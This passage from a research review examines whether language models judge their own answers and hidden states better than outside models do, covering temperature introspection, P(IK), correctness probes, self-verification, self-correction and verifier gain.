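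Song and colleagues tested the temperature example in two studies with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first study, they asked each model for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or simply a sentence. The subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from the video game *World of Warcraft*. They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 responses per model. In the same response, the model had to reflect on its sentence and then say whether the temperature was "high" or "low".

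The models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. Three of the four also answered "high" more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

For the second study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared the writing model's own judgment of its temperature, which they call self-reflection, with two kinds of prediction. In within-model prediction, the same model saw the sentence and a description of the prompt in a new conversation, while in across-model prediction a different model saw them. Self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction. Models also predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models, and did no better than random guessing in either setting.

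The first study suggests why. Each kind of prompt ran equally often at high and low temperatures, so a judge that answers "high" for crazy sentences and "low" for factual ones will be right about half the time. The predictors could have corrected for this, since their instructions named the kind of sentence requested, but evidently they didn't.

The judges therefore tied near chance. This seriously weakens the case for calling the temperature example introspection, since even the lightweight definition requires reports to be accurate. It doesn't show that outsiders can infer a model's temperature as well as the model can, because none of the judges could infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* overstates the result when it says the study shows that an outside model can infer the temperature.

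The self-judge was also at a disadvantage because it wrote its verdict at the temperature it was trying to guess, which could be as high as 2, while the predictors ran at 0. Comparing within-model with across-model prediction avoids this problem, and it showed no advantage either. But a model's hidden states never contain its temperature, so failure on this task is weak evidence about whether a model can detect that it was unsure of a fact.

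### Whether trust requires second-order computation

Some researchers think introspection requires more than a reliable advantage over outsiders. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four criteria from Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a change in the state would change the report. The process must be internal, which rules out inferring the state from the model's own output. The report must also come from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

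Singh and colleagues make a similar demand, which they call second-order computation. They compare it to "reflective" programs, which not only use the values in memory, as ordinary programs do, but can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. All language models use their hidden states, and the question is whether they also obtain and use descriptions of those states. A bimetallic strip, for example, bends as the temperature changes, but calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless some larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

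A user deciding whether to trust a verdict doesn't seem to need any of this, since a simple threshold rule can catch errors too. Li similarly thinks metacognition has no obvious practical benefit for explaining models.

The best argument for the stronger demand is that a self-judge may fail in new situations. A model might have learned that its short answers about obscure places are usually wrong. It could then judge its answers to a geography quiz very well but be useless at judging its own legal advice. We might expect a model that represented its own uncertainty to cope better with the change. But a developer can test this directly by comparing the self-judge with an outside judge on legal questions. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for signals that carry over to the relevant range of cases, that the model uses to hedge or to control what it does, and that can vary independently of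 the cues that usually trigger them. If the self-judge still outperforms the outside judge wherever people use it, the absence of second-order computation gives no further reason for distrust. Knowing how the verdict arises matters more where nobody can check the answers, because the developer then has to extrapolate from cases that people could check.

### A checklist of confounds

Five things can create a false gap between a self-judge and an outside judge, or hide a real one: unequal ability, unequal information, questions that are hard for every model, training on the model's own record, and cues in the input.

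Unequal ability is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that models A and B each judge both models' answers, with these invented results:

| | Answers written by A | Answers written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by A | 80% | 82% |
| Judged by B | 70% | 72% |

An experimenter who tested only A's answers would see the self-judge win by ten points and might announce that A knows itself. But A also wins by ten points on B's answers, so it is simply the better judge. If $a_{JW}$ is the accuracy of judge $J$ on answers by writer $W$, the average advantage of judging one's own work is

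$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{AA} - a_{BA}) - (a_{AB} - a_{BB})\right],$$

which here comes to zero. Now suppose that A scores 84% on its own answers and 78% on B's, while B scores 70% on A's and 76% on its own. Then $s$ is 6 points, so each model does better on its own work than its general ability would predict. Anyone who wants B's answers checked should still ask A.

The formula assumes that a judge's ability and the ease of the answers add up, which fails when scores approach 100%. Xiao and colleagues therefore run every model against every other, and pay particular attention to two models with the same number of layers and the same width. Ashuach and colleagues found the pattern in the table in real data. Where one model predicted its own answers better than the other models did, it was also the best at predicting the others' answers.

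A self-advantage in such a table might also come from shared habits of wording. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) separates self-knowledge from shared wording by giving models three roles. One model makes a forecast, one predicts which considerations the forecast will turn on, and one extracts those considerations from the finished text. Self-knowledge should help when the same model predicts and forecasts, while shared wording should help when the same model predicts and extracts. With two models filling the three roles in every combination, the advantage from self-knowledge was marginal at most. Song, Hu and Mahowald address the related problem that every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. They included models that differed only in the random seed used for training, and found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity explained.

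The self-judge and the outside judge should get the same text. Their information is unequal if the self-judge still has reasoning that the outside judge never saw, or if the outside judge has an answer key. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models predicted their own behaviour from a bare description of the situation, the correlation with what they did was 0.04. It rose to 0.19 when the models also saw records of their past behaviour. That increase could easily be mistaken for self-knowledge, but a separate model with the same records reached 0.28.

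When a question is hard for every model, an outside judge can predict the writer's failure from its own, which can hide any private information the self-judge has. Ashuach and colleagues therefore score judges on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They don't train the judges on those questions alone, because the two models' results there are exact opposites and a judge could learn to reverse its own signal. Scoring on these questions still overstates how much a self-judge would add on an ordinary mixture, because the outside judge's own success or failure is always misleading there.

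A model trained on its own marked answers may outperform an untrained outside judge only because it has seen those answers and marks, so the outside judge should be trained on them too. Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to predict. Blandfort and Pawar found that their trained models were partly describing how they behaved before training, so experimenters have to measure the behaviour again afterwards. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the original model fixed and training a copy to explain it, though they accept that this isn't strictly self-explanation.

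Singh and colleagues showed that classifiers that see only the input can predict even a label computed from a model's hidden states. One remedy is to hold the text constant. In the *In-Context Neurofeedback* experiments, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score that depended on its hidden states, so it could not infer from the words what the score measured. This remedy doesn't work for judgments of correctness, because the same answer to the same question is always equally correct. Experiments on correctness have to compare the self-judge with capable readers of the same text.

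## Predicting whether its own answer is correct

A developer can ask a model about its accuracy before or after it answers a question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called the two resulting probabilities P(IK) and P(True). P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being right.

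An outside judge that knows the capital of Australia can assess the answer "Sydney" without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. But to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, the judge has to predict what the model knows. If privileged access helps at all, it should therefore help more with estimating P(IK) than with judging a given answer.

### P(True) and P(IK)

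Kadavath and colleagues tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights. To measure P(True), they had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and took the probability it gave to "(A)". The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 0.5. P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples of the task.

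To train the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and counted how many were right. They then trained an additional output of the model to predict that share from the question. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUC of 0.864. For the same classifier, its AUC was 0.928 on arithmetic, which was not in its training data, but only 0.606 on filling in the missing last word of a story.

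P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The model estimated an 18% chance that it would correctly answer which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. This increase is sensible, but any reader who saw the article would make the same adjustment.

None of these scores shows that the model has private information, because an outside judge might have scored as well. Kadavath and colleagues made two comparisons between models. They had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size, and found that larger models were better judges and that small models' answers were easier for models of all sizes to judge. Someone using a small model would therefore have done better to have a large model judge its answers.

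The other comparison controlled for size. Models A and B had the same architecture and 12 billion weights each, but had learned from different collections of text. Kadavath and colleagues trained each of them to predict A's success on trivia questions and, separately, to predict B's. The AUCs were:

| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier built from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
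| Classifier built from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Starting from B helped in predicting B, but starting from A did not help in predicting A. The average advantage of judging one's own work, $s$, is 0.013 here, or about one AUC point. Kadavath and colleagues called the results mixed but encouraging.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

Later researchers looked for signs of correctness inside the model. According to Ashuach and colleagues, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Hadas Orgad and colleagues, 2024) found that hidden states carry a good deal of information about truthfulness, concentrated at particular tokens. These states may encode the right answer even when the model writes a wrong one.

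Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on the internal states of six models at the first token of each answer. The classifiers predicted whether the answer was right with about 75% accuracy, and usually beat the confidence that the model stated when asked. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, always guessing the more common outcome scored 59.1%, the model's stated confidence 59.9%, and the best classifier 77.9%. For Llama 3 8B, however, stated confidence did slightly better than the classifiers.

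If a probe predicts whether a model's answer is correct better than the model's own report does, the model contains information it isn't reporting. That information isn't necessarily private, because another model's states might predict the same successes and failures. For example, most models are likely to get a question about an obscure medieval treaty wrong, and any of them might represent the question as obscure.

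### Two large models predicting each other

Xiao and colleagues focused on comparing a model's predictions about its own answers with another model's predictions about them. They collected models' written answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and had another model mark them using the answer key. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on roughly 10,000 examples to predict their own and each other's marks, and tested them on 3,500. The judge saw both the question and the answer in one version, and only the question in the other, as with P(IK).

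| Judge and writer | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUC | With answer: accuracy | With answer: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judging Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama judging Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen judging Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Llama judging Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

When the judges could see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%. The effect is clearer in their tests on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The smallest, with 4 billion weights, judged its own answers with 68.7% accuracy, and the largest, with 27 billion, judged those same answers with 83.1%.

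Hiding the answers removes most of the benefit of knowing the subject. Without seeing the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. A judge that always predicted success would also score about 78%, so these accuracies are weak evidence. The AUCs, 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen, are more informative. They show that both judges had learned something about which questions Llama would get right, and that Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

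Qwen did lead by three AUC points in predicting itself. Averaging over both models gives $s = 0.013$, almost exactly the value from Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. Xiao and colleagues also tested two pairs of smaller models in the same way, and these give 0.009 and 0.005. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the paper's conclusion that models have little or no advantage is reasonable. But the results don't rule out a private signal worth about one AUC point.

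With the answers visible, $s$ becomes slightly negative, about −0.02 for the large pair. One likely reason is that a model judges the falsehoods it has learned to be correct, while another model may have learned the truth.

Training might have hidden some natural ability of models to judge themselves, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models judge themselves and one another without training. The average AUC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged others. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five.

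### One predictor for eight models

If judging correctness is mostly a general skill, a judge should be able to learn it from other models' mistakes. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the marked answers of eight models, which ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They call the trained judge a Generalized Correctness Model. For comparison, they also trained eight specialists from Qwen3-8B, each on the marked answers of only one model.

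The general predictor beat the specialists on all eight models, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.041 in AUC. It did better even on Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, with an AUC of 0.867 against 0.835 for the specialist trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. It also beat a specialist on Phi-3-mini, a model whose answers it had not been trained on. The general predictor was trained on eight records and each specialist on only one, so part of its gain may come from having more examples.

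Xiao and colleagues removed information from the predictors' input to find out what they relied on. Seeing the writer's chosen option as well as the question raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 points and the specialist's by 4. This suggests that the general predictor mainly learned to apply its own knowledge to an answer. In the version that showed only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the writer's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3% but barely changed the AUC (0.852 to 0.847).

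The skill transferred less well to a new kind of question. On trivia, the predictor trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as one trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

The general predictor had an AUC of 0.849 on Llama3-70B's answers, while Llama's own untrained "yes" probability had an AUC of 0.584, although Llama is nearly nine times as large as the predictor. This isn't a fair test of privileged access because only the predictor was trained to judge answers, but a developer choosing between the two would still pick the predictor.

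### When models agree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that comparisons like these could miss private information, because an outside model that gets mostly the same questions right and wrong as the model it judges can predict that model's results from its own.

The test used probes on three models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model read a question, and a probe on its hidden states at the last token predicted whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe read the target's own states, and an outside probe read those of another model. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). An embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't write answers, served as another outside model.

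On the full sets of questions, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probes did somewhat better on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting whether the other two models' answers were correct. Gemma therefore probably just represented the questions well.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. On the remaining questions, where one model was right and the other wrong, self-probes did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they still had no advantage in mathematics.

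The factual advantage is often given as about 5%, which is a share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, not five AUC points. In a later run that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's self-probe closed 6.8% of this gap on TriviaQA, a lead of only 0.034 in AUC. The other significant leads, averaged over layers, were between 0.015 and 0.032. With the larger model included as a possible outside model, two of the original nine advantages were no longer statistically significant.

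### Whether the disagreement test is fair

Scoring only disagreements, the questions that exactly one model gets right, removes the benefit of the outside probe's shortcut, but it also penalizes the probe for using it. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, two models get the same 50 right and the same 30 wrong, only the target gets another 10 right, and only the outsider gets the last 10 right. A probe uses the outsider's states to predict perfectly whether the outsider will succeed, and makes the same predictions for the target. It will be right about the target on 80 of the 100 questions and wrong on all 20 disagreements. A self-probe that guessed at random would be right on only about 50 questions overall, but it would be right on about 10 of the disagreements, compared with none for the outside probe.

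This reversal appears in real data from Kadavath and colleagues' two models. B's classifier gave an average P(IK) of 0.477 to questions that only B answered correctly and 0.409 to questions that only A answered correctly. Anyone who used it to predict whether A answered those questions correctly would be misled. This is a more extreme case than Ashuach and colleagues' test, because the classifier was trained on B's record of correct and incorrect answers, while their outside probes were trained on the target model's.

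In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider whether disagreements might be harder questions, on which hidden states behave differently. They argue that difficulty would harm both kinds of probe equally, whereas outside probes were harmed much more. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about difficulty, but a reversed signal would also harm outside probes more.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of each probe's AUC. Dividing a self-probe's lead by the share of the gap it closed gives the distance from the outside probe's AUC to 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA this is $0.034 / 0.068 = 0.5$, so the outside probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. For Qwen-3-32B on the same dataset, the outside probe scored about 0.46 and the self-probe about 0.49, which is no better than guessing. These estimates average over all layers, including early ones that contain little useful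 information. At the best layers, the self-probes' AUCs are between about 0.53 and 0.61 on factual questions, so they do seem to detect some signal, though choosing the best layer tends to inflate a probe's score.

The results still give some evidence of private information despite this handicap. An outside probe can be misled in this way only if the outside model's states carry information about its own success that doesn't apply to the target. That information is model-specific, and there is no reason to think only outside models have it. But the handicap makes the size of the advantage uncertain, because part of the gap may come from the outside model's misleading signal rather than from information in the target's states.

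A fairer test would train one probe on the outside model's states and another on both models' states, then compare them on all the questions. If the target's states contain useful private information, adding them should improve the predictions. Until someone runs this test, the experiments that trained each model on both models' records are the better guide to how much self-access helps on an ordinary mix of questions. They suggest it adds about one AUC point at most.

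### Why facts might differ from mathematics

Anyone reading a question about Australia's capital can tell that most models will probably answer it correctly, because Australia is well known. But the question doesn't show whether a particular model's training linked Australia more strongly to Canberra than to Sydney. That depends on which texts the model was trained on and how often, and its hidden states may reflect whether it has found a strong association.

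The pattern across layers fits this explanation. On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage was close to zero in the early layers, which mostly handle wording. It became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there. Ashuach and colleagues cite other research that places factual recall in the middle layers.

Much of the signal that predicts correctness comes from how familiar the subject is to the model. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. Models partly share this familiarity, since a famous person is likely to be familiar to all of them, but models trained on different text will differ in which obscure names are familiar.

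A mathematical problem shows more of what makes it difficult, such as the number of steps and the techniques it requires. The same features may be hard for models of similar ability, and an outside model can represent those features as well as the target can. For GSM1K, a set of school word problems, the list of names and nouns was useless, presumably because a phrase like "savings account" doesn't indicate what calculation is needed.

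The timing of the probes may also explain the difference. They read the model's states at the end of the question, before it had written anything. Factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the model may already have retrieved most of what it needed. Mathematical answers could include up to 2,048 tokens of working, and any mistake partway through had not yet happened. The result is therefore about predicting success in advance, and does not show whether a model has private information when it checks a finished solution. The GSM1K comparison also rests on only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models, though MATH supplied more than 2,500.

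### From a probe's signal to a model's verdict

Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on thousands of marked examples to read the models' hidden states. They never asked the models whether they would succeed, and a model that replies to "Is that right?" may not use the information the probes use.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* gives an extreme example, in which a model with 0.6 billion weights had to say whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and each of the rest had one altered detail. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right on exactly half. Yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

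Most of that information had reached the model's output. The model favoured "yes" for every conclusion, but more strongly for valid ones, so the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores had an AUC of 0.887. Requiring a larger difference before accepting a conclusion raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In models with 4 and 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over these output scores shrank to about 0.01. The conclusions came from a prepared dataset, so the experiment tests judgement in general rather than a model's judgement of its own output. But it shows that a strong bias towards "yes" can alone make a model appear unable to judge correctness.

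A probe trained to detect whether a model's answer is correct may also be detecting whether the model thinks it is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two using cases where they conflict. Four models answered mathematical problems and questions about film actors, then said whether they believed their answers. Lu kept only the confident judgements and compared right answers that a model had rejected with wrong answers that it had endorsed.

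A probe that detected correctness should score right answers the model rejected higher than wrong answers it endorsed. After the early layers, the usual kind of correctness probe more often did the opposite. Lu also built a probe using only labels of which answers were correct, not the models' verdicts, and tested it on the subject it hadn't been built on. In all eight tests, its scores matched the model's verdicts rather than the truth.

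These are unusual cases, chosen because the model's confident verdict was wrong, and Lu doesn't estimate how common they are. When the verdict is right, a probe that detects the model's verdict gives the same result as one that detects the truth. But such a probe misses errors that the model itself judges correct, which an outside judge that knows the answer can catch.

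## Checking its own finished solutions

A model can find a mistake in its own work without knowing anything about itself. Filling in a hard Sudoku grid can take a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A model that rereads its solution and finds an error may be benefiting only from the fact that some answers are easier to check than to find, and any capable reader would benefit from that too.

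In what researchers call self-verification, a model judges whether its own finished solution is correct. This can improve the model's results even if the check uses no private information. To show privileged access, the model would have to check its own solutions better than an equally capable outside judge does.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much checking adds. One model, $f$, writes many answers to each question, and a model $g$ scores them. The scores determine how much each answer counts, for example 1 if $g$ accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the reweighted answers minus the accuracy of the original ones:

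$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f),$$

where $J$ is average accuracy, $\hat{u}_g$ is the score from $g$, and $w$ turns scores into weights. The paper's example concerns a babysitter who earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. Three of the model's five answers are right. The judge accepts two of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 points.

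When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures the benefit of self-verification. Song, Zhang and colleagues tested base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The smallest models could solve some mathematical problems, but with nearly every checking method they gained nothing from judging their own answers. The smallest Qwen-2 model's gain of 3.39 points in the table below is an exception. The researchers also varied the writer and the judge separately. The table gives the gap in percentage points for four sizes of Qwen-2 on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, with the judge's probability of "Correct" as the score.

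| Writer | Judged by 0.5B | Judged by 1.5B | Judged by 7B | Judged by 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.39 | 8.41 | 13.38 | 24.91 |
| 1.5B | 5.16 | 5.27 | 11.84 | 21.60 |
| 7B | 4.88 | 5.29 | 4.66 | 11.48 |
| 72B | −4.10 | −1.51 | 0.98 | 2.38 |

The diagonal entries are no higher than the trend along each row would predict, though they should be if the models had useful private information about their own solutions. The 7B model gained less from judging its own answers than it would have from the 1.5B model's judgments. That reversal disappeared when the judges had to write a justification and a score, but the 72B model was still by far the best judge of the 7B model's work. It can probably solve most school problems itself and compare the results, so the largest gaps may be due more to its mathematical ability than to checking being easy.

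Checking offers little advantage on questions of fact. A judge needs to know Australia's capital to reject "Sydney", and a model with that knowledge would probably have answered correctly. Most of the models that Song, Zhang and colleagues tested gained nothing from checking on tasks that required retrieving information. *The Future of Facts* (2026) did find a gap between checking and answering in experiments with invented facts, but only at certain levels of exposure to the data. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that several open and commercial models weren't reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at answering.

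### Self-correction since 2023

Self-correction requires more than self-verification, because the model also has to repair the mistake. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) included this among several negative results and concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available, or after fine-tuning on a large amount of data.

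A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by inserting the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own reply, then letting the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error is in the model's reply:

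$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models had much of the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. Ordinary sets of example replies contain almost no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while text from models trained to reason is full of them. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

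But these errors were planted, and many were very simple. Tsui also collected real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So presenting a real mistake as the user's usually wasn't enough for the models to catch it, though an outside judge with different knowledge might have.

A fresh conversation removes the stored hidden states as well as the earlier text, so comparing reviews from fresh and continued conversations is a rough test of whether those states help. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts. A score combining the share of errors the model found with the share of its reports that were genuine was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session with the full history, a difference that could easily be chance.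 The result gives no sign that the stored states made the model a better reviewer, but the evidence is weak because the errors were again planted and Song had to drop one run whose records could not be confirmed as genuine model output.

The largest change since 2023 is that many developers now train models by rewarding correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, and let them reason at length before answering. These models often stop to check a step partway through, which complicates any test of how well they check their finished solutions.

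### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison of self-judges and outside judges. It tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, matrix multiplication, competition mathematics and general knowledge. Each judge read a problem and a solution, reasoned in writing, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The solution came from the judge itself, another model in its family (such as a different size of Qwen3), or a model in another family.

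Lu and colleagues wanted to know how much a user would benefit by asking for new solutions until the judge accepted one. They measure this with verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right. If the solver is right with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of right solutions and a share $q$ of wrong ones, then

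$$\text{verifier gain} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)q} - p.$$

The share $q$ is the false positive rate. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right. When it judges its own solutions, it accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, or 57 right and 28 wrong. About 67% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 7 points over the original 60%. Now suppose an outside judge accepts 85% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones, or 51 right and 12 wrong. About 81% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 21 points. The outside judge rejects more right solutions, so the user has to request more attempts, but the solutions it accepts are more likely to be right.

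A judge's accuracy can rise while the gain shrinks. The self-judge in this example gives the correct verdict on 69 of the 100 solutions. If the solver were right 90% of the time and the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions stayed the same, 88.5% of its verdicts would be correct, but the gain would fall to 2.4 points.

The formula gives the exact benefit of repeated sampling only when all the problems are alike, but a real set includes some that the solver almost never gets right. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the procedure for 144 pairs of solver and judge, with up to ten attempts at each problem, and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

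Models gained least from judging their own solutions, somewhat more from judging those of other models in their family, and most from judging those of other families. Better solvers did not gain more from self-verification. They accepted more of the wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Self-verification added almost nothing for the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

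Part of this pattern would appear even if judges had no special difficulty judging their own work. Each judge's cross-family result averages over many solvers, most of them weaker than a strong judge. Weak solvers leave more room for improvement, whereas a judge can add at most 10 points to a solver that is already right 90% of the time. Weak solvers also fail on easier problems, where mistakes are easier to spot. A strong model's mistakes tend to come from hard problems, so any judge of similar ability would probably accept many of them.

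The same difficulty affects Lu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training. Training made both families, particularly Qwen3, better at solving problems and at judging other families' solutions. But when the trained models judged their own solutions, their false positive rates rose and their gains shrank. The improvement across families is good evidence that the models became better judges, because they were still judging largely the same solutions. The decline in self-verification is harder to interpret, because the trained models' own solutions also contained far fewer errors to find.

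### Errors that the solver and the judge share

Lu and colleagues also looked for a connection between gain and similarity. They used a separate text model to convert each model's solutions into vectors, and measured how closely the vectors from two models pointed in the same direction. Among 108 cross-family pairs, when the solver's writing was more like the judge's, the judge accepted more wrong solutions and the gain was smaller. This might be because similar models make the same mistakes. But strong models may also write alike, and there is less room for gain with any judge when the solver is strong.

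In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models that process both images and text answer questions about medical images. Every model then judged the wrong answers from all six, in fresh conversations where the prompt did not reveal which model had written an answer. The analysis controlled for differences in how lenient the judges were and how convincing each writer's errors were.

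After these adjustments, all six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. On these figures, a model that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

The most likely explanation is that a model that misreads an image once will misread it again. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they repeated the original error or something compatible with it in 79% of cases. Sharing weights with the model that wrote the answer was therefore a disadvantage in finding errors. It might also make a model more willing to accept its own correct answers. The comparison didn't cover this, so the result doesn't show that self-judges are less informative overall.

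Checking for one distinguishing detail worked better than a second look. The model first identified the smallest visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. This check led it to withdraw 23.9% of its mistaken acceptances and 12.1% of its correct ones. The model can evidently detect some of its own errors if the check doesn't repeat the original task.

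### Checks that the model has already made

Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain so little from judging themselves partly because they have already checked their work. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The two older families also gained more from self-verification.

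Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong on its first attempts, then notices and fixes 30 of those mistakes before it finishes. It submits 80 right solutions and 20 wrong ones. If a later check works the same way as the earlier ones, it will find nothing wrong with the remaining 20. The model will accept all 100 solutions, and its verifier gain will be zero, even though checking has raised its accuracy by 30 points.

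A small gain is therefore poor evidence that a model can't detect its own errors, and phrases such as "let me check" are poor evidence that it has detected any. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer. Lu and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and counting phrases doesn't show which checks were useful.

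A better experiment would prevent a reasoning model from checking its work as it writes, then have both that model and an equally capable outsider judge the result. If the model found more errors than the outsider, it might have privileged access that it normally uses before it finishes. If the two did equally well, the early checks probably depend on the written working, which anyone can read. Under either explanation, a user who already has the finished solution will gain little by asking the same model to check it.

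### Choosing among its own attempts

Judging solutions matters most when a model has produced several and they disagree. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared judges on the same solutions, which avoids the main weakness of Lu and colleagues' averages. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters attempted each math problem four times. If the answers differed, a judge examined the solutions and could replace the most common answer with another. The judge was either the solver itself or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and both used the same prompt and decision rule.

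Self-judging lowered accuracy by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points on three benchmarks compared with always taking the most common answer, although the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance. The larger judge raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of right solutions a judge accepts divided by the share of wrong solutions it accepts. A higher ratio means that an acceptance is stronger evidence that the solution is right. In the invented example, the self-judge has a ratio of 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and the outside judge has a ratio of about 2.8. In the experiment, the self-judges' ratios were 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while the larger judge's were 47.5 and 11.8.

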